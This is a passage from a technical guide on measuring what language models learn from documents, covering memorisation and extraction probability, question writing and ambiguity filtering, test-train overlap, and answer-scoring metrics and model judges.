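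The model may also have trained on very similar text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on ordinary web text. They then searched for documents whose first 25 tokens led a model to produce the next 25 exactly. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, they found about 152,000 such sequences. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

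A stricter filter deleted any stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. Models trained on the remaining text completed about 1% of the sequences. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for some of the sequences that models still completed after filtering, and found near-duplicates of every one they checked. Under the stricter filter, more of the completed sequences were simple patterns that a model can continue without having memorised them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

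They also trained existing models on altered copies of a single text. A Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce a social media post word for word from copies with about half the tokens replaced by random ones. A tester who finds surprisingly low perplexity on a held-out document should therefore search the training data for close variants as well as exact copies.

In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) prompted the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with excerpts from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects and collected stretches of its output in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. They divided these into 4,701 overlapping windows of six tokens and searched for each one in the training corpus. Only 41% had an exact match, ranging from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs.

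The true share may be higher, because the search tool used a different tokenizer and could have missed some matches. About a fifth of the windows repeated part of the prompt, which makes text easy to predict whatever the model trained on. Since the model wrote these passages itself, a tester can't use the 41% to estimate how often low perplexity on an existing document would be misleading.

Low perplexity is still some evidence of memorised text. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that 50-character snippets have lower perplexity, on average, when they appear in a large reference corpus. Measuring perplexity before training as well helps to separate the possible explanations, because boilerplate and text close to something in the original pretraining data should already have low perplexity at that point.

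### Verbatim continuation

A more demanding test, used in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, is whether the model can complete a passage exactly when given its opening. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. They often prompt the model with 50 tokens and check whether it reproduces the next 50 under greedy decoding, in which it chooses the most probable token at each step.

A model can fail a test of verbatim reproduction because of one wrong token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model reproduces 36 tokens and then ranks the correct next token second. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token there and never returns to the target text. But if the model samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it produces the whole target 16.2% of the time.

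Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability of an exact continuation. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p_z$, the number of attempts needed for a probability *p* of at least one success is

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

With $p_z$ = 0.162, a 90% chance of success takes 14 attempts.

The tester can compute $p_z$ without generating any text. As *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains, one pass over the known passage gives the probability of each target token, and multiplying these gives $p_z$. Perplexity is calculated from the same probabilities, so if the model samples from them unmodified, the chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly is the perplexity on those tokens raised to the power −50. A model can therefore predict a text quite well and almost never reproduce it, since that chance falls from 61%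 at a perplexity of 1.01 to under 1% at 1.10 and about one in 70,000 at 1.25.

If only generated text is available, the tester can sample many continuations and count the exact matches. Hayes and colleagues did this with 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed with the calculation.

They then tested 10,000 emails from the training data of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the targets, while repeated sampling could reproduce up to 9.04%. An exact match shows that the model has memorised the wording, but a failure doesn't show that it lacks the facts, because a continuation that names the right person still fails if it changes one word.

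A model might also produce a target by chance if given enough attempts. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails the model had not trained on. Even with 500,000 attempts per email, only 0.3% of the unseen emails had a 90% chance of an exact match, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a spam collection, so their style did not closely match that of the training emails, but the difference in rates is large enough that chance probably explains few of the successes.

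## Writing questions and removing ambiguous ones

A tester can compute losses directly from the text, but closed-book accuracy also depends on how good the questions are. Unclear questions lead to wrong answers even when the model has learned the facts, which exaggerates the gap between low perplexity and low accuracy. Questions the model can answer by guessing make that gap look smaller than it is.

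Models now write most of these questions from the source text, mainly because researchers need so many. Park and colleagues wrote 375 by hand for their 75 news items. Jiang and colleagues had almost 2,000 film articles with about five questions each, or nearly 10,000 in total. But a model that writes with the passage in view tends to leave out of its questions whatever the passage makes obvious.

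### What a usable question needs

A usable question names its subject and makes sense to someone who has never seen the passage, so it can't rely on "he" or "the second experiment". It has one correct answer that doesn't change over time. The median household income in the United States changes every year, so a question about it has to give the year. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of benchmarks for factual accuracy, has a similar rule and gives "Who was the US president in 1995?" as an acceptable question.

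The answer should also be hard to guess. Calderon and colleagues reject a question that asks which language the book *Toki Pona: The Language of Good* fully describes, because the title contains the answer.

Jiang and colleagues built their dataset, Wiki2023, with a single short prompt containing the opening section of an article and a request for questions and answers covering all aspects of it. Every question had to name the article's subject, and answers were supposed to be a few short phrases separated by commas. This produced an average of 4.93 questions per article.

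The published examples for *Oppenheimer* show the limits of these instructions. "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" is clear on its own. "Who stars as J. Robert Oppenheimer in the film?" contains the required word only in the character's name, so it doesn't identify the film, and other actors have played him in other films. A program that checked for the title would miss this ambiguity. Another question asks which aspects of Oppenheimer's life the film focuses on. The reference answer lists his studies, his direction of the Manhattan Project and his 1954 security hearing, but a model that knew all three could easily word them differently.

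### Types of ambiguity

"When did it premiere?" has two faults. Outside the article, nobody can tell what "it" is, and a film can have premieres in several cities. Jiang and colleagues' version, "When did Oppenheimer premiere in Paris?", fixes both. The most common problems are:

| Problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing subject | What did the diary become a symbol of? | Identify the diary |
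| Several events | When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | Ask for the London premiere or the cinema release |
| Unclear level of detail | Who produced *Isi & Ossi*? (Netflix) | Ask which company produced it |
| Several true answers | What film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival? | Add the director |
| Disputed value | When was Mother Teresa born? | Remove the question or accept both dates |

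The Harry Potter example comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), the first study to measure this problem at scale. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. When a question had several answers, the workers rewrote it once for each answer. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had more than one plausible answer.

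Min and colleagues then sorted 100 of the questions by type of ambiguity, counting some more than once. The most common problem, at 39%, was an unclear event, such as when two characters marry in *Grey's Anatomy*, since they do so informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Unclear properties came next at 27%, such as whether an episode count includes a special, followed by unclear names at 23%. These rates may not apply to questions written from a document. People who search the web often don't know the subject well enough to be precise, but a model with the article in its prompt has the details and may leave them out.

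*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates questions whose wording is visibly ambiguous, such as "Who won?", from those that seem clear until one knows the subject. A careful reader can catch the first kind unaided, but finding the second kind requires a search. The Harry Potter question, for example, seems clear until one reads that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November.

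Ambiguity labels can be wrong too. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) re-examined AmbigQA in *What Is a Clarification?* and found questions labeled ambiguous that had only one answer as worded. For example, a worker had added a version of "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" about the first woman, which is a different question. They also found missing interpretations and factual errors, so the original count is too high in some places and too low in others.

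Tang and colleagues also point out that ambiguity depends partly on what the model knows. An ambiguous question can penalise a model for knowing more. The answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. After training on the article about the 2016 film, a model that knows only that film will answer "Johansson", while one that also knows the older film may answer "Holloway" and be marked wrong.

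A model may also ask for clarification, such as which film the user means. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) counted such replies on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, many with ambiguous names. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 asked for clarification in 21.7% of its responses, and did so at least once in 32 attempts on about two-thirds of the questions. The automatic scoring marked all these replies as incorrect.

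When sources disagree about a value, the tester has to decide which answer counts as correct. *Blind Men and the Elephant* cites one website that gives Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August 1910 and another that gives 27 August. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) recommends stating whether answers must agree with a reference text or with the facts. If the test is meant to measure what a model learned from a document, the document's value is the natural reference. But a model that gives the other date may have learned it from another source, so removing the question is usually safer.

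Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark from 4,326 short factual questions to 1,000. They made most of the cuts for reasons other than ambiguity. For example, they removed many near-duplicates, including most of a group of 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Of the 1,218 questions left at a later stage, they removed 101 that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources and 44 whose sources disagreed on a number. They also gave some numerical answers an acceptable range.

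These repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted. The model hadn't changed, so the 4.4-point gain came entirely from changes to the questions and reference answers. The gain is small compared with the gap between perplexity and accuracy in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, but large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

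### The WikiProfile pipeline

Calderon and colleagues built a more elaborate process for WikiProfile, the benchmark behind their comparison of stored and recalled facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the automatic steps:

1. **Pages.** The researchers sampled the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages.
2. **Answers.** Gemini marked names, dates and other entities in each paragraph and chose up to three as possible answers. The preceding text had to point to one answer without giving it away. "Airlink is based in Johannesburg" fails as a lead-in to "South Africa", which anyone could add. After further checks, the researchers balanced the topics and answer types and kept 5,000 candidate facts.
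3. **Direct questions.** Gemini wrote a question for each fact, using the passage's own words and only the details needed to identify the subject.
4. **Refinement.** One prompt made questions more specific, for example by changing "who" to "which company", and rejected 45 that it could not repair. Another removed unnecessary hints, such as "defending champion" from a question about the 1966 Stanley Cup Finals.
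5. **Search.** Gemini answered each question with the help of Google Search. A separate prompt read the answer and rejected the question if the answer asked for clarification, gave several possibilities or depended on the interpretation. This removed 10.6% of the questions.
6. **Reverse questions.** Gemini swapped the subject and the answer. A question about which bassist helped to form the band Love and Money became one about which band he helped to form. Gemini then checked that each pair asked about the same fact in both directions and that neither answer was guessable or likely to change. This check removed 31.5% of the remaining facts, and another search removed 13.1%.
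7. **Rewording.** Gemini rephrased both questions in everyday language and wrote a version to follow the original passage. More searches removed 5.5%, leaving 2,357 facts. The researchers then dropped facts with very long questions or very short passages, which left about 2,200.
8. **Manual validation.** The researchers read some of the remaining facts and removed 43, just under 2%. The final benchmark has 2,150.

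The check on question pairs removed the most facts, roughly 1,300. It targeted mismatched pairs, guessable answers and answers that change over time, so the number removed is a poor measure of how common ambiguity was. The process also discarded a fact if any one of its questions failed, so a tester who needs only direct questions could keep many more facts.

In the manual step, the researchers read only the 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed at least one question. This was an efficient way to find wrong reference answers, since good models will usually fail those questions. But it could only raise the four models' scores, because the researchers removed questions the models had failed and never looked for easy questions the models had passed. The increase is small, at most about two percentage points, because the researchers removed only 43 of 2,200 facts. They also checked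 50 facts on which three of the four models were wrong, and found three more errors.

Searching the web for other possible answers works only for facts that exist outside the document. If the corpus is invented, the tester can search its other documents for a second diary or premiere that also fits the question.

### The blind check and the with-document check

Two automatic checks work for any corpus. In the blind check, a model that has never seen the source text tries to answer the question. In the with-document check, a model answers with the source text in its prompt. The results suggest what to do with each question:

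| Blind | With document | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Keep it, subject to the checks for ambiguity |
| Correct | Correct | Remove it, because the answer is guessable or already known |
| Wrong | Wrong | Read it, because the wording or the reference answer may be faulty |
| Correct | Wrong | Read it, because the reference answer may conflict with the document |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran both checks on their 7,500 questions about fictional events. GPT-4o, which had written the questions, answered each one first without the document and then with it. The researchers told it to reply with a fixed phrase if it didn't know the answer. GPT-4o then graded both attempts with access to the document and the reference answer.

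The researchers used only the blind check, not the with-document check, to remove questions. In the multiple-choice experiment, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 540 questions after training that it had missed before. GPT-4o had failed 43 of those questions, or 8%, even when given the document. Some of the 43 probably have faulty wording or reference answers, and a correct choice on a faulty question is weak evidence of learning.

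A model allowed to say it doesn't know will guess less often, so this blind check may miss some guessable questions. Asking for a best guess several times is stricter, but for multiple-choice questions the rule has to allow for lucky guesses. With four options and four independent random guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Removing every question guessed correctly at least once would therefore discard about two-thirds of a good set. Kirchenbauer and colleagues later produced a second multiple-choice set with four blind and four with-document attempts per question, and recorded the average of each.

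The tested model's score before training works better as a baseline than as a filter. Deleting every question the model already answers correctly sets its starting score to zero, but it may still guess some of the remaining questions correctly after training, and those guesses would look like learning.

Neither check reliably detects questions that fail to identify their subject. One of the 3,036 questions that survived is "What did the diary become a symbol of?" A model can't answer it blind, and with the document in the prompt, it is clear which diary is meant. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the question is asked closed-book, so someone has to judge the question without seeing the document.

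### Filtering by hand

Automatic checks leave faults that human readers can find. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Write the rules before reading any questions, as yes-or-no items. Does the question identify its subject? Is there exactly one correct answer? Is the required level of detail clear? Will the answer stay the same? Does the document state the reference answer?
2. Show each reader the question alone for the first four rules, and only then the document and reference answer.
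3. Have two people judge every question independently, without seeing the tested model's answers.
4. Measure their agreement before they discuss anything, then let a third person settle the differences.
5. Publish how many questions each rule removed, and release the removed questions if possible.

The third step prevents readers from looking harder for faults in questions that the model failed. Similarly, *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, chose 150 items to audit without using any model's responses. Two of its six annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each item, and both answered yes to all three for 149 of the items.

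Agreement needs careful reporting, because two readers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the two readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. If each reader approves 95% of the questions and they agree on 95% of them, then $p_e$ is 0.905 and kappa is only 0.47.

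Two readers can agree closely and still both misapply the written rules. Under the rules in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of false and overconfident answers, requests for missing information counted as abstentions, but two raters both labelled all 19 such replies in their shared sample as incorrect. A later review of 468 replies changed 247 labels. The same could happen with questions, for instance if both readers accepted ones with missing subjects, so someone should check a sample of their decisions against the rules.

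The reported error rate also depends on how the sample is drawn. *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark of conversational memory, audited 100 items, 70 of which an automatic check had flagged as doubtful, and found that only 69% of the reference answers were correct. Flagged items made up about 14% of the candidates, and most were left out of the released set. After weighting the results to match the released items and including a second audit, *MOSAIC* estimates that 97.8% of its answers are correct. Anyone who checks suspicious questions first needs a similar correction, or a separate random sample, to estimate the overall error rate.

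### The costs of filtering

WikiProfile dropped 57% of its candidate facts between the first question and the final set, and the remaining facts are not a random sample. Facts that link two distinctive names are the most likely to be kept. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, "What company owns WWWQ?" has one answer, Cumulus Media, but the reverse question has many because the company owns many radio stations, so the fact is dropped. Explanations, arguments and lists are also hard to turn into questions with one short answer. A high score on the remaining questions doesn't show that the model learned those parts of the document.

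Filtering can also favour well-known facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* requires Wikipedia to support every answer to its closed-book questions and chooses questions that reflect the interests of many users. *Blind Men and the Elephant* looks for obscure facts, but it too requires independent, authoritative sources for every answer. Checks using models, the web and people, along with removing duplicates, cut its 8,254 candidate questions to 1,094. Such requirements reduce errors, but they conflict with the aim of testing knowledge of one document, because the model could have learned a fact from the other pages that confirm it.

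Filtering for difficulty instead lowers scores. Haas and colleagues finished by discarding 73 questions that all the leading models in their filter answered correctly, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6. This leaves more room to measure future improvement, but the score no longer estimates the share of ordinary facts that a model knows.

A tester can limit these problems by reporting accuracy both before and after filtering. When comparing accuracy with perplexity, the tester can also compute the answer-token loss in the document for only the facts whose questions remained after filtering, because perplexity on the whole text also covers material those questions don't test.

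### Keeping training questions out of the test

Instruction-tuning questions can give away test answers even if no question appears in both sets, because a paraphrase is enough.

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that 28% to 34% of the test questions they sampled from three popular datasets had a paraphrase in the training set. All three datasets had random splits with no exact duplicates. They took 1,000 test questions from each dataset and searched its training set for questions with similar answers, and annotators judged whether any were paraphrases. On a sample of 100, two annotators agreed 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. Most paraphrases differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

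They then scored closed-book models separately on each group of questions. For Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches, the exact-match scores were:

| Test questions | T5, 11 billion parameters | BART | Copying from the nearest training question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.6 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| Paraphrase in the training set | 77.2 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Only the answer in the training set | 22.2 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
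| Neither in the training set | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The last column shows results for a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. It matched BART, a smaller language model, although it stores only the training pairs. The T5 model came from Roberts and colleagues' work on closed-book questioning, so repeated questions also explain part of its success. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are less likely to appear in the last group. The questions in that group may therefore be harder for other reasons, and overlap may not explain the whole difference.

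The simplest protection for a test on source text is to divide the documents before anyone writes questions, as Jiang and colleagues did with their film articles. Documents about the same event should stay together. Two of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' questions, one from a corporate manual and one from an encyclopedia entry, have the answer "Lake Ypsilon" because both documents describe the same event. Training on one document could help a model with the other.

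Some training and test questions will unavoidably have the same answer, since many films share a director or a release year. The tester can report accuracy separately for the test questions whose answers also appear in the training set. Any worked examples in the prompt also need to be checked for answers that appear in the test set.

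## Asking the questions and scoring the answers

A tester with a clean set of questions still has to decide how to ask them and which answers to count as correct. Either decision can change closed-book accuracy by tens of points without any change in what the model has learned. The tester therefore has to use the same settings and metric for every model and training stage being compared.

### Settings that change the score

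A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question or a whole paragraph. Worked examples in the prompt show it what an answer should look like, so Jiang and colleagues gave the original Llama-2 five question–answer pairs.

Such examples can raise a score far more than they improve the answers. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, on 301 questions from Natural Questions. Its exact-match score was 12.6% without examples and 33.9% with 64 of them. When people checked the answers, the figures were 71.4% and 75.8%. Accuracy as judged by people rose by only about four points, so most of the 21-point rise in exact match came from answers worded more like the references.

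The same effect can distort a comparison before and after training. Instruction-tuning teaches a model the usual length and wording of reference answers, which raises exact match even if the model learns no new facts. Training on raw documents can make a model lose that answer style, which lowers exact match even if the model learns new facts. Jiang and colleagues used 64 question–answer pairs to guard against this during ten passes over the film articles. A tester who leaves out such pairs should read some of the wrong answers to see whether they are wrong names or not answers at all.

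The next setting is whether the model answers by greedy decoding or by sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens, and a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, greedy answers were correct 21.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% for an answer picked at random from 1,000 samples and 22.0% for the most common answer among the 1,000.

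Greedy decoding suits a single headline figure because it is easy to repeat. Samples show how reliably the model gets each question right. Calderon and colleagues drew eight answers per question at a temperature of 1 and computed

$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. They counted a question as answered if *g* was above 0.5. This gives a different figure from the average of *g*. If a model were right 60% of the time on every question, its average would be 60%, but with enough samples nearly every question would pass the threshold.

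Many current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which can raise closed-book accuracy even on simple facts. Calderon and colleagues tested every model with reasoning on and off. They turned off built-in reasoning by setting its effort or budget to zero, and they prompted models without it to reason step by step. Only the final answer should go to the scorer. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early literacy, strips out the reasoning so that a long trace cannot dwarf the answer. A model may also mention the right name in its reasoning and then reject it, and a search for the reference string would wrongly mark that as correct.

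Scoring also needs a rule for refusals. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its accuracy is 60% of all questions but 75% of those it attempted. Closed-book accuracy as defined here counts all questions, so it is 60%. Calderon and colleagues instead left out unattempted and partly correct answers, which made up less than 5% of responses, and other ways of handling them made almost no difference. Abstentions can be far more common. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 37 of 180 answers (21%) were abstentions.

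The prompt also affects this number. Gekhman and colleagues told two of their models to try their best to answer, but to reply "None" if they could not. It is safest to report correct, wrong and refused answers separately.

When a program cannot read a multiple-choice answer, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* never counts it as wrong. Either a model judge works out which option the answer refers to, or the benchmark drops the question from the total. The benchmark records which method produced each verdict, so a reader can still calculate the score under the strict format.

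### Exact match, token F1, containment and ROUGE-L

The simplest metrics compare strings of text. Exact match usually works like this:

1. Convert the answer and every reference to lower case.
2. Delete the punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce repeated spaces to one and trim the ends.
5. Score 1 if the answer now equals any of the references, and 0 otherwise.

Kamalloo and colleagues follow the scoring code for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016. The average over all questions is the exact-match accuracy.

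Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Despite its name, it normally counts words and not the model's own tokens. If the normalised answer has $n_a$ words, the reference has $n_r$, and they share *m* words in any order, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_a + n_r}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer that is in the reference and the share of the reference that is in the answer. If a question has several references, the answer gets its highest score against any of them.

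ROUGE-L also takes word order into account. It replaces *m* with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. The rest of the formula is usually the same, although some software reports only the share of the reference covered.

Answer containment scores 1 if the whole normalised reference appears anywhere in the answer. Jiang and colleagues use it as a second metric, which they call "answer recall". Aji and Cohn (2025) also use it for closed-book questions in *LORAXBENCH*, a benchmark for 20 Indonesian languages. They warn that it may be too strict and compare it with a model judge.

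Here is how the four metrics score some invented answers, using the same normalised words throughout:

| Reference | Model's answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th century | 10th | Yes, if the question asks which century | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| France, Belgium, Italy | Italy, France, Belgium | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Jennifer Lame | The film was edited by Jennifer Lame. | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
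| July 11, 2023 | July 21, 2023 | No | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

Exact match rejects all four answers, including three that are correct. Token F1 gives the wrong date the same score as "10th" and a higher score than the sentence that names the right editor, so no F1 cut-off could accept that sentence and reject the date.

Containment depends on which text is longer. If the reference were "10th" and the model answered "10th century", the answer would score 1. When the reference is "Jennifer Lame", containment also gives full credit to "either Jennifer Lame or someone else", and to an answer that names her only to rule her out. Very short references need particular care, because a program that ignores case and searches for characters instead of whole words will find "US" inside "music".

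When the answer is a list, as it can be for the film questions, the tester can split the model's answer and the reference answer at the commas and compare the items as sets. Exact match and containment would both mark a correct list wrong if its items were in a different order.

### How much the metric matters on the film questions

Jiang and colleagues report three of these metrics. The results below are for Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, so they are useful for comparing the metrics but are weak evidence of what current models can do.

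| Test | Exact match (%) | Containment (%) | ROUGE-L (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, before training | 9.5 | 10.0 | 21.2 |
| Closed-book, after training on documents and then questions | 30.3 | 34.7 | 47.4 |
| With the document, before training | 72.2 | 75.4 | 91.5 |

The ROUGE-L column averages partial credit, so 47.4 does not mean that the model answered 47.4% of the questions correctly. With the document in the prompt, the 72.2% of answers that matched exactly should each have scored about 1. That leaves about 19.3 points for the other 27.8% of answers, an average of roughly 0.69 each. Either a correct answer in different words or a date with the wrong day could score 0.69.

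With-document accuracy is a practical ceiling for the closed-book score, because faulty questions, incomplete reference answers and a strict metric lower both, however well the model has learned the article. It is therefore fairer to compare the closed-book score of 30.3% with the with-document score of 72.2% than with 100%.

The trained model could in principle score above the 72.2% ceiling, which comes from the untrained model with five examples in its prompt. Training on questions about other films may have taught the trained model to word its answers more like the references. Giving the trained model the documents as well would produce a tighter ceiling.

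The choice of metric changes the closed-book and with-document scores but has little effect on the gap between them. After training, the closed-book score is 41.9 points below the with-document score by exact match, 40.7 by containment and 44.1 by ROUGE-L. Strict scoring therefore cannot explain most of the gap.

### Correct answers that string matching misses

Kamalloo and colleagues collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 question-answering systems and had two people check each one, with a third settling disagreements. The reviewers accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. More than half of these meant the same as a reference answer. Typical pairs were "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", or "citizens" and "ordinary citizens". Punctuation can also cause a mismatch, because deleting the hyphen turns "s-block" into "sblock", which does not equal "s block".

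Other correct answers were missing from the reference list, a problem that no rule about spelling or word order can fix. For example, one question asked for a former name of Beijing, and the list included "Peking" but not "Jicheng", which is also correct.

These errors affect some systems more than others, so they can change a ranking. With 64 examples, InstructGPT came eleventh of the 12 systems by exact match and first by human judgement. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared five systems. When people did the scoring, the top two swapped places on Natural Questions, but the ranking on TriviaQA stayed the same, perhaps because TriviaQA lists many alternative names for its answers.

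Feng and colleagues found that exact-match errors could also reverse a conclusion about a model's confidence. They compared models' stated confidence with adjusted versions of it, using the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness. The adjusted confidence scored 0.239 better than the stated confidence against exact-match labels, but 0.103 worse against human labels for the same 141 answers. Exact match had marked 48 of the 115 correct answers as wrong, which made the models' high confidence look unjustified. On a second set of answers, the stated confidence again scored better against human labels, but the difference was much smaller and may have been due to chance.

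In that pilot, exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers. Containment missed only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. Both metrics erred mainly by rejecting correct answers, which will usually make a model seem to know less than it does.

### Model judges

A model judge can recognise the same answer in different wordings because it compares meanings. It normally receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and returns a verdict. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, call this answer matching, to distinguish it from asking a judge to decide without a reference whether an answer is correct.

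Giving the judge the reference answer makes a large difference. Chandak and colleagues tested judges on difficult mathematics problems for which a program could check the answers. They measured agreement using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference, well above DeepSeek v3 without it.

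Chandak and colleagues found a similar pattern on science and general-knowledge questions, where people graded 800 responses for each of two benchmarks. Recent judges given a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Judges without one did much worse, and in at least 80% of their errors, the strongest of these judges accepted a wrong answer. The researchers had first removed questions with several possible answers or too little detail, so these results apply only to similarly well-specified questions.

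Answer matching need not take more computing than a multiple-choice test. Models tended to write longer responses when they could see the options, and the extra text took more computing than running the judge.

The prompt also affects the quality of a judge. Gekhman and colleagues found that simple instructions, and even a general request to reason step by step, did not work well enough with their judge, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They wrote out a procedure for each type of question instead. For spouses, the steps were:

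1. If the reference is not a person, report a faulty reference.
2. If the answer is not a person, mark it incorrect.
3. If both refer to exactly the same person, mark the answer correct.
4. Otherwise, check again that they are different people. If so, mark the answer incorrect. If not, report an error.

The instructions told the judge to ignore spelling errors, abbreviations and hedging as long as the answer referred to the right person.

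### Where judges go wrong

Early judge models too often accepted wrong answers when they were long. Kamalloo and colleagues identified 47 InstructGPT answers that contained unsupported details and that human reviewers had marked wrong. As judges, InstructGPT accepted 30 of them and GPT-4 accepted nine. Short answers reduce this risk, which is another reason to ask for only the name or date.

Later judges have often been too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that the raters accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to the raters, partly because the judge rejected answers that agreed with the reference but gave less detail.

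An incomplete reference can mislead even a careful judge. Feng and colleagues took answers from five older systems, including GPT-4, and had people check the facts independently. The table shows the average credit each scoring method wrongly gave or withheld on 384 of the 998 answers, weighted to represent the full set.

| Method | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
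|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Token F1 | 7% | 67% |
| Containment | 6% | 28% |
| BEM, a small model trained to compare answers | 40% | 15% |
| Judge with the references, giving yes-or-no verdicts | 3% | 20% |
| Judge with the references and retrieved facts | 7% | 8% |

Exact match did much worse here than in the pilot, where it missed 42% of correct answers. This is probably because the older systems gave more of their answers as full sentences. The judge that was given only the references did far better but still gave correct answers a fifth less credit than they deserved.

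Feng and colleagues developed the last method in the table. It accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise checks the answer against a short note based on Wikipedia. A model writes the search queries from the question alone, so a plausible wrong answer cannot bias the search towards evidence that supports it. A test on source text can use the original passage instead of the note, and must do so for invented documents because Wikipedia doesn't cover them.

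Leaving out answers that judges label "cannot judge" can bias the accuracy figure. In Feng and colleagues' development data, 79–89% of such answers were correct. Someone should read these answers, or the tester should at least report how many there were.

The order of the texts in the prompt can also affect a judge's verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges that had to choose the better of two responses. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time it saw the same prompt, with a reliability of 0.992, but it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, averaged over both orders. Checking an answer against a reference is a different task, so this bias may be smaller there, but it is easy to test for by swapping the two texts. The metric in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) scores each answer under two prompts with the texts in different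 orders, then averages the scores.

### An audit in numbers

Gekhman and colleagues tried exact match first and used the judge only for answers that didn't match. To check the judge, they labelled 1,080 of its verdicts by hand, half acceptances and half rejections. Wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, so a simple random sample of that size would have contained fewer than 20 correct answers.

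The figures for the spouse questions were:

| Group | Answers | Checked by hand | Correct in the sample | Estimated correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 669 | None | Assumed all correct | 669 |
| No exact match, judge accepted | 2,887 | 135 | 129 | 2,757 |
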